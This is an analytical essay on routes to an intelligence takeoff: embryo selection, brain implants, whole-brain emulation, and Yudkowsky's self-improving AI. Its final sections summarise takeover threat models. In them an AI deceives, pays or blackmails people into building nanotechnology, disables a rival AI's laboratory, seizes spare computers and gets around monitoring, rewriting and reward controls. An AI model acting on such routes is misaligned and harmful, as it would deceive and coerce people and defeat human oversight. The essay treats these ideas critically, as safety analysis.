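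The sceptics and the company disagree less than their tone suggests, since their results for 10 embryos differ by less than half a point before the correction for test error. The correction is reasonable in principle, because choosing an embryo affects a child's ability, not their luck on test day. But its size depends on how unreliable the short test is, and outsiders cannot reproduce the score because the company keeps its exact method secret. The score also works less well for people without European ancestry, keeping about two thirds of its strength among African American children.

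Side effects are harder to rule out. Carmi Lab warns that a genetic tendency towards higher IQ is associated with higher risks of anorexia and autism. The company looked for autistic traits in American children with high scores and found no increase, but that test compared children from different families. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a review, reports that professional societies consider the practice not ready for clinics. According to Gwern, the first child chosen by polygenic score was born in mid-2020, so the predictions can't yet be checked in adults who were selected this way.

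If the corrected figure is right and every couple in a country chose among 10 embryos, average IQ would rise by about 7 points in a generation. Average IQ scores rose about that fast in many countries during the twentieth century, at roughly 3 points a decade, and nothing like a takeoff followed, though researchers still dispute how much of that rise was real intelligence. The effect would be larger at the top. If the whole bell curve moved up by 7.3 points, the share of people above 145 would go from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 170, which might speed up science noticeably. But Gwern doubts that more than a tenth of Americans would ever go through IVF for this purpose, so the real change would be much smaller.

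### Breeding in the laboratory

Larger gains need several generations of selection, which would normally take a century or more. Iterated embryo selection would fit them into a few years. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits the present form of the idea to Shulman in 2009. The bioethicist Robert Sparrow described the same loop as "in vitro eugenics" in a paper on eggs and sperm made from stem cells (Sparrow (2013) uses the phrase for deliberate breeding in the laboratory). Shulman and Bostrom's version, which *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) quotes, has four steps:

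1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn the cells into sperm and eggs, which should mature within six months.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

Ten rounds of selection at six months each take five years, while ten human generations take at least 200. Selecting over many rounds also gains more than a single choice from the same number of embryos, because each round recombines the DNA of the embryos chosen in the previous one. Choosing 1 in 10 ten times means testing 100 embryos for each line of descent and has an upper limit of about 130 points, compared with a gain of 18.8 points from choosing once among 100.

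That upper limit again assumes a score that explains half the variance. With the newer commercial score, the same arithmetic gives a limit of about 80 points. If the score still predicted intelligence at such extremes, the average child would still be far above nearly everyone who has ever lived.

The procedure would be expensive, but a laboratory would have to complete it only once, since the final cells could supply any number of embryos. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory would need to start with many donors or use some of its selection to remove harmful recessive variants. Either way, the children would be less related to the couple raising them and more related to one another, so parents might not want these embryos. Gwern notes that another generation crossed with the parents' own cells would restore the family resemblance but undo most of the gain.

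An improvement cycle, in the sense that matters for takeoff, is complete only when the children have grown up and can work on the next method. The same scientists run all ten rounds over five years, so none of the rounds is such a cycle.

### The missing biology

The AI researcher Beren Millidge, in an essay of November 2025, lists five technologies that a large programme of this kind would need, and none was ready for it:

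- **Eggs and sperm from ordinary cells.** Researchers had produced them in mice but not in humans.
- **Artificial wombs.** As far as Millidge knew, nobody had brought any animal from fertilisation to birth in one.
- **Cheap and reliable sequencing of embryos.** This was the closest to being ready.
- **Much larger association studies.** Existing ones had too few people and poor measurements of the traits.
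- **Reliable editing at many places in the genome at once.** The gene-editing tool CRISPR had made editing practical, but hitting many targets without errors was still a major challenge.

The main limit on embryo selection is the supply of eggs. A woman produces only a few in each round of IVF, and doctors cannot safely stimulate many more. If a laboratory could turn skin cells into eggs, one couple could choose among hundreds of embryos. Iterated selection requires this step, because an embryo has no eggs or sperm to breed from.

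Forecasts for this step vary widely. In 2013 Katsuhiko Hayashi, a leading researcher on mouse eggs, thought that human use might be 10 or even 50 years away. The prediction site Metaculus, as cited on the EA Forum, gives a median forecast of 2033 for the first human birth from such cells. Even after a successful birth, most of the work would remain, because iterated selection would need the whole sequence to succeed ten times in a row without accumulating damage. Gwern also warns against assuming that laboratory success leads to clinical use. Many people expected human cloning long ago, but as far as anyone knows it has never happened.

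Editing could in theory overcome the shortage of eggs, because it changes an embryo directly instead of relying on a lucky combination of genes. But it requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, and most variants in a polygenic score are only markers that tend to be inherited along with a nearby variant that has the effect. Selection works without this knowledge because the chosen embryo carries both variants, whereas editing the marker alone changes nothing. Each correct edit would also add very little, so a large gain would take hundreds of edits, each with some risk of damage elsewhere in the genome. Gwern, writing about the technology of 2016 and 2017, thought editing did not scale beyond a few changes. Writing an entire genome from scratch would remove that limit, and he estimated that the first one would cost about a billion dollars.

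### Millidge's timeline

Millidge estimates that no one could deploy these technologies widely for 15 to 30 years. The children would then need at least 20 years before they contributed much to science or the economy. Millidge's estimate of the total is at least 40 to 50 years.

The sum is actually 35 to 50 years. Millidge also expects the enhanced scientists to need some more years to solve particular problems. Those years could explain why the range starts higher, but they would raise its upper end too. Counting from November 2025, the first large group would start work between 2060 and 2075.

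Each part of the estimate could be wrong in either direction. A small group of children could be born well before wide deployment, and a few hundred exceptional scientists might matter more than millions of slightly brighter office workers. But 20 is young for a scientist, and most do not lead their own research until about 30. In 2014, Bostrom added up the delays differently and got 35 to 45 years for a weaker form of selection, allowing five to ten years to gather the genetic data, ten for parents to take up the method and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up. Much of the first decade was spent gathering that data.

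Money would not be the main limit. Millidge guesses that each child would cost $100,000, roughly what IVF with a surrogate mother costs now. At that price, a trillion dollars a year, about what companies spend on data centres, would pay for 10 million children a year, as many as are born in China.

This route leads to a soft takeoff because each new generation needs about 20 years to grow up. Suppose the first enhanced generation starts work in 2060 and immediately knows how to design a better one. After five years of laboratory breeding and 20 years of childhood, the next generation would start work in 2085, or in 2100 if the first started in 2075. Brilliant researchers and AI could shorten the laboratory work, but not the childhood. The cycle could therefore shrink from 35 or 50 years to a little over 20, but then it would stop shrinking, unlike the cycles in Yudkowsky's series.

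The same delay gives other people time to respond. Clinics, surrogates and nurseries for millions of children would be hard to hide, and Millidge points out that the first births would give 10 to 20 years' warning. A government could use that time to change the law on later births, but it could not undo the births that had already happened. Millidge also doubts that the new generation would share everyone else's values.

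Even so, adoption could speed up suddenly. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, between 13 and 28 percent of people approved of selecting embryos for intelligence. Only 18 percent of Americans said they would use IVF to treat infertility before the first IVF birth in 1978, but 53 percent did soon after. Parents who disliked embryo selection might also change their minds when their neighbours' selected children started outcompeting their own for university places.

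MIRI thought in 2013 that iterated embryo selection might be the only form of intelligence amplification, apart from whole-brain emulation, strong enough to change the odds of building safe AI before unsafe AI. It could not tell whether the odds would improve or worsen. Smarter people might be wiser, but they might also speed up general AI research more than safety research, since general AI research is easier to divide among many people.

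### Pearce's biological explosion

The philosopher David Pearce, in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, agrees that inherited changes will be slow, taking hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, which he calls "not a BioSingularity". But he argues that people will not have to wait for their children, because adults will edit their own genes, become more intelligent, and use that intelligence and better software to make the next edit. He expects this process to start slowly and then become explosive, with both soft and hard takeoffs possible.

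Editing the genes of adults would answer the objection that enhanced children must first grow up. If an adult could make an edit and judge its effect within a year, ten cycles would take a decade. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion would then apply to such a person as well as to a machine.

Editing an adult brain is harder than editing an embryo, because the new genes must get into billions of cells that have already grown and connected, rather than one cell or a few. Many of the variants in a polygenic score may also act mainly while the brain is developing, in which case adding them at 40 would do little. Edits can have side effects too. In Pearce's own example, researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene called NR2B, and the mice learned better but also seemed to feel more pain. Pearce suggests that a person might correct this by adding a second gene that dulls pain, but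 he concedes that the complications would soon multiply. He also accepts that proper human trials would take decades, and expects enthusiasts to skip them. They might, but without trials it would be hard to know which of several edits had helped, and each cycle depends on knowing that.

Other methods for living adults are weaker still. Stimulants and similar drugs typically improve results on tests of memory or attention by 10 to 20 percent, and these gains may not last or carry over to real work. Bostrom doubts that any simple chemical could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent, because evolution would probably have found such an easy improvement already. Better nutrition helps malnourished people, but only brings them up to the normal range. Severe iodine deficiency, for example, lowers a child's IQ by about 12 points, and iodised salt prevents it for a few cents per person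 a year.

### Where the gains might stop

Selection can only rearrange variants that some donor already carries. Each round makes the good variants more common among the embryos, and once every embryo carries a good variant, selection can gain nothing more from it. Strong selection also loses some useful variants when the embryos carrying them score badly for other reasons. Gwern describes this as a trade-off between a large gain now and a larger total gain later.

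Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, and each person has only some of the good ones, which leaves a large stock of variation to draw on. Shulman and Bostrom therefore put the limit at almost 300 IQ points above today's average. But nobody knows what such a score would mean, because IQ is a ranking. On a bell curve, a score of 200 corresponds to about one person in 76 billion, and 76 billion is roughly nine times the number of people alive. No association study can include people like that, so every prediction about them extrapolates linearly far beyond the data.

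The relationship could stop being linear for two reasons. First, each variant's estimated effect is partly noise, so the harder a laboratory selects for the highest score, the more it selects for variants whose effects the study overestimated. Millidge warns of this and concludes that extreme selection would need far larger studies. Second, genes could interact. Adding up small effects works quite well within the normal range, but variants that each help an ordinary brain slightly might not help when one brain has thousands of them.

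Breeders have moved animals and crops far outside their original range, so an early limit on intelligence gains is not certain. If gains did start to taper off at, say, 60 IQ points above average, the first enhanced generation would still include the most capable scientists in history. To go further, those scientists would need to find rare variants or design genes that no human has carried. They would get their first evidence of whether a new design worked at full strength when its carriers grew up.

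## Brain implants and uploaded minds

Enhanced children need about twenty years to grow up, so a faster route would have to start with adults. A brain implant would connect an adult's brain to a computer, but the person would still think with a biological brain at its usual speed. Uploading would replace the brain with a computer simulation that could think as fast as its hardware allowed, so a takeoff led by human minds would not have to be slow.

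### How much a faster link could add

Vinge thought in 1993 that direct links into the brain were feasible at low data rates, because people learn flexibly and engineers might not need to target exact neurons. He wrote that even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to communicate by choosing from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit a second, but engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

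Adding a fast new pathway to the ones the brain already has would be harder still. Vinge suggested putting the electrodes in place while the brain was forming, starting with animal embryos. If that is the only way to do it, adults could not get the most powerful implants, and everyone would have to wait for another generation to grow up.

A fast link also helps only if the person has enough to send. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. They count only the choices that change the outcome of a task, not details such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An advanced typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

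Tasks with little or no movement give similar results. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded study it before putting the blindfold on. One record holder took in about 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 12 bits a second. A champion at memorising packs of cards took in 18 bits a second. The light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can pass on about 1.6 billion bits a second, but the brain discards nearly all of that.

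Elon Musk founded the implant company Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for communicating with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he used, and that a telephone would work just as well.

The figure of 10 bits a second is approximate. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It lists speech at 39, well above their 13 for a narrator reading English aloud, mostly because the higher estimate makes less allowance for how predictable language is. Matt Angle, who runs Neuralink's rival Paradromics, has a commercial reason to want a high limit, but in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* he also puts it at less than 50 bits a second.

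All these measurements come from people using their ordinary senses and muscles, so they can't rule out a faster stream of thought that is never expressed. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, leaves open how large such a stream might be but doubts that more electrodes would release much of it. An implant might detect a word that its user is only considering, reading silently or trying not to say. The user still has to choose the word before it counts as something they have said, and choosing takes time. Software that predicts the next word can eliminate some of these choices, so gains are possible, but Jiang expects the gains to shrink as the number of electrodes grows.

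Going from 10 bits a second to 50 would make a typist five times as fast, but it would raise a researcher's output by much less. If a researcher spends two hours of an eight-hour day typing and talking, even a link that made both instant would raise output by only a third, because the other six hours of work would take as long as before. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, and a faster connection to a computer would not change that.

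Sending information into the brain has similar problems. People already read at 28 to 45 bits a second, so it isn't clear that reading speed limits them. Jiang also argues that nobody could upload a skill such as playing the piano, because the pattern in one pianist's brain depends on that pianist's hands, hearing and years of correcting mistakes. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to upload.

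### Implants in late 2026

Reuters reported that Neuralink's trials had 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 by January 2026. By November 2026 they had more than 30. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. The trial is for people with ALS, a disease that progressively paralyses the body. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the company did not announce the trial's size or length, and that the implant remains experimental.

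A surgeon places the device in the skull, and a robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain. Software then turns the brain activity that accompanies an intended movement into a command for a cursor or keyboard. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) reports that several participants control a cursor faster than the 8 to 10 bits a second able-bodied people typically reach with a mouse, and that some type 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. These figures come from Neuralink itself. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a review from January 2026, notes that most information about Neuralink's results comes from trial registrations and company posts.

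The most thoroughly documented user is a man with ALS who has a different implant. Nature Asia's *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026) describes how Nicholas Card and colleagues followed him for almost two years. He used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and communicated nearly 2 million words, at an average of 56 a minute. He rated 92 percent of the sentences as at least mostly correct. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (2026), two people with paralysis typed at up to 22 words a minute by attempting to move their fingers.

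Zheng and Meister's conversion, which allows five characters to a word and one bit to a character, puts these speeds on one scale:

| Method | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted typing, two participants | up to 22 | 1.8 |
| Imagined finger movements, Neuralink | 40 | 3.3 |
| Attempted speech, Card's participant | 56 | 4.7 |
| Advanced typist using hands | 120 | 10 |
| Neuralink's goal for decoded speech | 140 | 12 |
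| Recommended speed for narration | 160 | 13 |

Even Neuralink's target speed is slightly slower than ordinary speech. Reaching it would transform the life of someone who cannot speak, but it would not help a healthy person communicate faster.

Other companies are at earlier stages or have had setbacks. Paradromics implanted its first participant in June 2026, and by September the system could speak words she chose in real time, including on a phone call with her grandchildren. Synchron avoids opening the skull by passing its electrodes through a vein in the neck. It had implanted its first-generation device in ten people, but in November it stopped enrolling patients for the second generation because of a problem with the lead connecting the electrodes to the electronics, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). The company had found no safety problem.

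China is ahead in sales. Its regulator approved an implant from Neuracle Technology in March 2026, and surgeons in Shanghai carried out the first commercial operation in July. The patient had lost much of the use of his hand in a car accident ten years earlier. Wang (2026), in *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab*, calls the operation the world's first commercial implantation of an approved device of this kind. By early December, about 120 people in China had lived with brain implants for more than a month, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum as 120 Patients Live With Implants*.

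All these results concern communication or control of a device, and none tests whether the user reasons better than before. An older experiment, by Robert Hampson and colleagues in 2018, came closer. They stimulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain that forms memories, in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes there. The stimulation patterns matched each patient's own activity during correct answers, and scores on a memory task rose by about a third. This was a narrow improvement in thinking, and because epilepsy often damages memory, the experiment may have restored an ability more than it enhanced one.

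Each round of improvement to brain implants takes years, though less time than a child takes to grow up. Neuralink needed almost three years to get from its first human patient to permission for a pivotal trial. Engineers can update the decoding software at any time, but new electrodes require new surgery, and a regulator can stop the whole process by withholding permission.

### Kurzweil's merger

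Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, expects a much deeper connection. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he forecasts that nanorobots will enter the brain through its capillaries during the 2030s and link the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet, to more layers of artificial neurons in the cloud. He expects this to expand human intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

The forecast depends on robots narrow enough to pass through blood vessels less than a hundredth of a millimetre wide. They would have to power themselves, communicate and sit beside huge numbers of neurons without harming them. Whether anyone could build such machines is part of the wider dispute about nanotechnology. Researchers would also have to work out what signals to send to the neurons. Implants in 2026 mostly read commands for movement and speech, which is far easier than writing a useful thought into a brain.

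A less obvious assumption is that engineers will have artificial cortex worth connecting to. It would have to do much of what human cortex does, and do it well. Software that good would be most of the way to an AGI, and it could run on its own before the nanorobots existed.

The 10-bit estimate does not rule out Kurzweil's merger, because the extra thinking would happen outside the skull and only the results would need to come back. But the outside part could improve at the speed of computers while the biological part stayed the same, which would make the takeoff about as fast as one led by AI. The merged person would be in much the same position as mathematicians who now check proofs they did not find.

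### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

Uploading removes the biological part altogether. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 technical report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, describes the three steps it takes.

The first step is to scan the brain, which present methods destroy in the process. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to one another. The result is a wiring diagram called a connectome.

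The second step is to turn the diagram into a working model. A connectome shows which neurons connect, but it gives only indirect evidence of how strong the connections are, how each cell responds to its inputs and how learning changes the connections. Modellers have to infer these from the shapes and types of the cells and from recordings of living tissue.

The third step is to run the model. A computer works out what every simulated neuron does in, say, the next thousandth of a second, then repeats the calculation for the following thousandth. The upload also needs a simulated or robotic body, or at least something to see and hear.

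Mapping has progressed a long way since the first complete nervous system:

| What researchers mapped | Year | Cells | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 neurons | about 7,000 |
| Human cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2024 | about 57,000 | about 150 million |
| Fruit fly, whole adult brain | 2024 | 139,255 neurons | over 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, one cubic millimetre | 2025 | about 200,000 | about 520 million |
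| *For comparison: whole human brain* | | *about 86 billion neurons* | *about 100 trillion* |

The images of the human fragment filled 1.4 petabytes. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so its images at the same resolution would fill about 1.7 billion terabytes. The finished model would be far smaller. Zheng and Meister estimate that 50 terabytes could record the strength of every synapse.

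Brain simulation is less advanced than brain mapping. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used the fruit fly map to build a computer model in which every neuron followed the same simple rule. When they switched on the simulated cells that detect sugar, the model activated neurons that a real fly uses to start feeding. It is impressive that the wiring alone was enough to produce this response. But all flies share this feeding reflex, and an upload of a person would also have to preserve what makes that person different from others, including memories.

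### Copies and speed

An upload is data, so anyone with the file and enough hardware can copy it. A copy of a trained engineer has the engineer's skills as soon as it starts running, which avoids the years of growing up and training that make every genetic method slow.

An uploaded mind's speed depends on its hardware because time inside the model is simulated. If a computer takes one second to calculate one second of brain activity, the upload lives at normal speed. If the calculation takes a thousandth of a second, the upload lives a thousand times as fast. It notices no change in itself, but the outside world seems almost to have stopped. At that speed, a 20-year career takes a little over seven days, and the upload lives through 83 years while a government spends a month deciding what to do.

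Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a brain model in which neurons only exchange electrical pulses would need about 10¹⁸ calculations a second to run at normal speed. The largest supercomputers passed that rate in 2022. A model that also included each cell's detailed electrical behaviour would need about 10²², and one that included the cell's chemistry would need about 10²⁵. Nobody knows which level of detail is enough to preserve a mind.

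Running an uploaded mind a thousand times as fast takes roughly as much computing as running a thousand copies at normal speed, so the owner of the hardware has to choose between speed and copies. The speed of light also limits how fast the mind can run. At a million times normal speed, the computer has a billionth of a second to simulate each thousandth of a second. Light travels only 30 centimetres in that time, which would make it hard to coordinate a machine the size of a building.

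Running an upload faster doesn't speed up work that has to happen outside the computer. An eight-hour laboratory experiment would seem to last 11 months to an upload running a thousand times as fast as a person, and a chip order that takes three months to arrive would seem to take 250 years. The upload would have good reason to work on things that need only thought and computing, such as better emulation software.

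### Hanson and Shulman on a takeoff by emulations

Hanson and Carl Shulman disagreed about how brain emulation would develop in a November 2008 exchange, which is included in the collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to emulate a brain once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, and most to fail. After the first success, investment would rise sharply, and the leader would probably be no more than a year ahead. Engineers would quickly make emulations much cheaper, but further savings would soon become hard to find. The leader would start selling emulated workers as soon as they cost less than human wages, and rivals would learn from leaks. He thought the leader might make trillions of dollars but would not take over the world.

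Shulman thought that a project in this position had a better option than selling. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project can copy its own best engineers, run them fast enough to learn whatever they lack and put them all to work on improving emulation. Its limit is then the supply of computers, because it no longer needs to hire anyone. Shulman put this in an equation:

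rate at which knowledge grows = *h* × *e*

Here *h* is the amount of hardware and *e* is its efficiency, meaning how many emulated researchers each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge, measured in researcher-years of work, raises efficiency, which makes room for more researchers, who add more knowledge. What follows depends on how much efficiency each gain in knowledge buys. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a month:

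- When efficiency grows with the square root of knowledge, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten doublings take 85 years.
- When efficiency grows in proportion to knowledge, each doubling takes a month, and ten take ten months.
- When efficiency grows with the square of knowledge, each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the last, and the whole series would be over in three and a half months.

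Shulman argued that a large increase in hardware would set off an explosion. More hardware only shortens every step by the same factor and does not turn diminishing returns into increasing ones. However, Shulman had in mind a jump from thousands of human researchers to millions of copies. A thousandfold increase would cut the 85 years in the first case to about a month, which is a hard takeoff by most definitions. But in the equation, a million researchers working for one day accomplish as much as one researcher working for 2,700 years. Research usually has steps that must come one after another, so the real gain would be smaller, though running each copy faster would recover some of it.

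Hanson objected that a project using its own emulations gives up the money it could earn by renting them out. He added that having something valuable to sell gives a firm no special ability to improve it. Yudkowsky replied that a project with the cheapest emulations also gets the cheapest research, and Shulman added that outsiders could not get the same return on their money while the design stayed secret. Shulman was more convincing on this point, since the rent an emulated engineer could earn matters little to a project that expects the engineer to multiply the value of everything it owns.

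Shulman and Hanson also disagreed about whether the copies would cooperate. Shulman imagined a government scanning a few loyal experts, testing the copies thoroughly and regularly restoring them from saved versions so that their aims did not drift. Such a project might build infrastructure within days and then extend its control to the rest of the planet. Hanson doubted that copies would stay so united ("Ever watch twins fight?") and compared Shulman's comments to "crazy paranoid rants". He thought emulation was no more likely to lead to war than other technologies that cut costs.

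Much of this depends on secrecy. If a project keeps its method secret for a year, Shulman's copies have far more time than they need. If rivals learn it within weeks, they all speed up together and nobody pulls far ahead. Even Hanson's version is fast by ordinary standards. In *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about an economy run by emulations, output doubles about every month.

Yudkowsky complained instead that emulations nobody improves are still people, and that a world full of them is "just more of the same but faster". He thought that anyone who could make emulations a thousand times as efficient without driving them insane would understand them well enough to make them smarter too. Shulman expected the emulations to go on to build an AI from scratch. In either case, the human phase of the takeoff might be short.

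### The bird and the 747

If uploads could cause a takeoff, it matters whether they arrive before AI does. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, argued that they almost certainly would not. He compared scanning a person neuron by neuron and upgrading the upload to superintelligence to enlarging a bird to the size of a Boeing 747. He thought it would be easier to build an AI from scratch, as with the aircraft, and then have the AI upgrade the human.

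According to this argument, a computer that imitates a brain has to reproduce every biological detail that affects thinking, so it needs far more computing power than the brain itself uses. By the time anyone can scan a whole brain in such detail, researchers will have spent years studying brain circuits closely and learning from them. Upgrading an uploaded mind also requires knowing what the parts of the brain do and how they contribute to intelligence. The brain did not evolve to be altered, and small changes can cause mental illness. Before all this is possible, someone will have more than enough computing power, and probably enough scientific knowledge, to build an AI.

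Yudkowsky was right that AI would come before uploaded minds. The largest brain maps cover a fly's brain and fragments of mouse and human cortex, while AI systems already solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

His reasons hold up less well. The chapter assumes that engineers must understand flight before they can build a 747. AI developers did not first reach an equivalent understanding of intelligence. They trained large artificial neural networks to predict human writing, then trained them further on tasks with checkable answers, and they still understand only parts of how the resulting systems work. Neuroscience inspired the first artificial neurons but contributed little to later progress, so AI needed even less brain science than Yudkowsky supposed.

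Whether Yudkowsky's claim about computing power holds depends on how detailed an emulation has to be. At the simplest of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels, running one person for a year would take about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, released in 2023. So if the simplest level is enough, uploading was held back by the lack of a scan and a good model of the neurons, not by computing power. At the next level, an emulation would take 10,000 times as many calculations, and Yudkowsky's claim holds easily.

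A trained AI also needs much less computing power than even the simplest upload. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) for each word or part of a word needs about 10¹³ calculations a second to write 50 words or parts of words a second, a hundred-thousandth of what the simplest upload needs. A company that has both would get far more work out of the same computers by running the AI.

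The second half of Yudkowsky's image, in which the 747 upgrades the bird, has begun to come true in brain mapping. AI traced most of the neurons in the fruit fly map, and it then took people about 33 person-years to correct its mistakes. At the same rate per neuron, correcting a map of one human brain would take about 20 million person-years, so the first human upload will probably have to wait for an AI whose maps need almost no correction.

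## Yudkowsky's scenario: a self-improving AI that builds nanotechnology

Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive before uploaded minds. He thought an AI that took over its own design might go from its programmers' level to far beyond it within weeks.

Yudkowsky first treated nanotechnology as a danger separate from AI. According to the forum post *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015. He put the chance that nanotechnology would wipe out humanity at 70 percent or more, and wanted to build a friendly AI quickly to prevent this. No such catastrophe happened in that period. By 2001 he was describing nanotechnology as something the AI would build for itself.

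### The assumptions of 2001

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out a plan for what he called Friendly AI, which helps people and does not harm them. The field now calls this work alignment. The plan starts from a seed AI, which must be able to improve even those of its own parts that make the improvements, but does not have to match a person when it begins.

The plan includes a table of paired assumptions, which come to this:

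| | Cautious for a forecaster | Cautious for a designer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Slow, with human help or work in the real world | Fast and self-directed |
| Ability needed to begin | Close to human | No general intelligence |
| Takeoff | Months or years to pass human level | Weeks or hours to superintelligence |
| Changes that the AI's good aims must survive | Minor | Drastic |
| Power | The AI depends on the economy and must cooperate | The AI has its own nanotechnology |
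| Mistakes | Someone can unplug the first version | The first version can contain no fatal mistake |

The columns differ because the cautious assumption depends on the job. In Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge, someone forecasting revenue should assume that half the expected number of drivers will turn up, while the engineer should assume ten times the expected number, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. The right-hand column contains the engineer's kind of assumption, so on its own it isn't a prediction. A few pages later, though, Yudkowsky wrote that he pictured an ultrarapid takeoff partly because he thought it was "actually the most likely scenario".

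The engineering rule only requires that a hard takeoff be possible and disastrous to ignore, so evidence that one is unlikely does little to refute the rule. The forecast, however, needs reasons to think a hard takeoff will happen, and most of the later argument is about those reasons.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI safe enough to hold nanotechnology would also be safe running a city's traffic. That is probably true, but perhaps nobody knows how to build an AI that safe. A team that assumes it will get no second chance also cannot rely on correcting the AI as problems appear, even though correction might work well in a slower takeoff. Yudkowsky accepted that overly cautious assumptions can make the problem impossible to solve.

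Yudkowsky did not think that an AI with nearly absolute physical power had to behave like a dictator. He argued that people abuse power because they evolved to, and that an AI need not share this tendency. He considered one future in which a superintelligence, the "Sysop", would act as an operating system for all the matter in human space. It would make it physically impossible to kill or alter people without their consent, and would otherwise leave them alone.

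### A week in the outside world

Yudkowsky's fullest account of the route to nanotechnology is in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008). He began by noting that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light, and that each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. He concluded that engineers could in principle build a brain that thinks a million times as fast as a human one, without making it smaller or colder.

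People often take comfort in the thought that an AI that depends on human hands can act only as fast as those hands move. Yudkowsky answered that a civilisation locked in a box, with only a very slow mechanical arm outside, would put all its ingenuity into using that arm to build a faster one. He imagined an AI doing this in four steps:

1. It learns to design molecules that do particular jobs.
2. It orders them from commercial laboratories over the Internet, and pays, blackmails or deceives someone into doing the physical work.
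3. The result is a crude molecular machine that accepts instructions.
4. That machine builds a better one, which builds a better one again, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

He guessed that this might take about a week. A mind running a million times as fast as a person would experience that week as about 19,165 years. Yudkowsky gives 19,500, apparently because he rounded a subjective year down from 31.6 seconds to 31.

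At the end of the week the AI has nanotechnology, which counts as rapid infrastructure because its basic operations are fast and because atoms are a ready supply of identical parts, so the machinery can copy itself. From then on, events happen at the AI's pace, and people would lose before they had decided to act.

Yudkowsky presented this route only as one he had thought of. He offered it as a kind of upper limit, since a mind with thousands of years to think would presumably find a better one. But it is an upper limit only if it works, and it has a weakness that more thinking time may not fix. The fastest laboratories he knew of took 72 hours to fill an order. The AI would have about 8,200 subjective years to plan while it waited, and would then receive one set of results. A week allows only two such rounds, so nearly everything would have to work the first time. Much of the dispute about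 nanotechnology is over whether thought can replace experiment to that extent.

The millionfold speed is also only a physical possibility. A language model that writes 50 words a second is 25 times as fast as an advanced typist. At that speed, the AI would do about six months of thinking in a week.

### One mind decides the outcome

The week matters mainly because of the first-mover effect Yudkowsky describes, in which the future depends mostly on the aims of whichever mind first crosses some threshold of ability. This effect assumes that the first AI to cross it can wipe people out if it is hostile or indifferent to them, and that it can stop any later AI from doing so if it is friendly.

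In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI learns to design proteins three days before its rival and develops nanotechnology six hours before its rival does. Six hours is about 680 years to a mind running a million times as fast as a person, and the leading AI uses its nanotechnology to disable the rival's laboratory. In another example, the first AI takes over the world's spare computers and keeps later AIs out.

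This changes who can control the outcome. If no single AI could do catastrophic damage, a majority of well-behaved AIs could restrain the others, and legislators could improve the odds by making developers publish their safety methods or pay for harm. With a first-mover effect, one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most AIs are well behaved. One success would also be enough for a good outcome. Yudkowsky found this more hopeful than it sounds, because he thought raising $100 million for one good project was much easier than changing the politics of the whole world. But that project would have to succeed on its first attempt, before anyone less careful finished.

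The programmers also could not depend on watching the AI, rewriting it against its will or keeping control of a button that rewards it, because a smarter mind might get around all of these. Yudkowsky thought the one indispensable protection was an AI that does not want to hurt people. He also had little faith in controls on hardware, because computers are far more widespread than the enriched uranium that nuclear inspectors look for, and are found even in phones and dishwashers.

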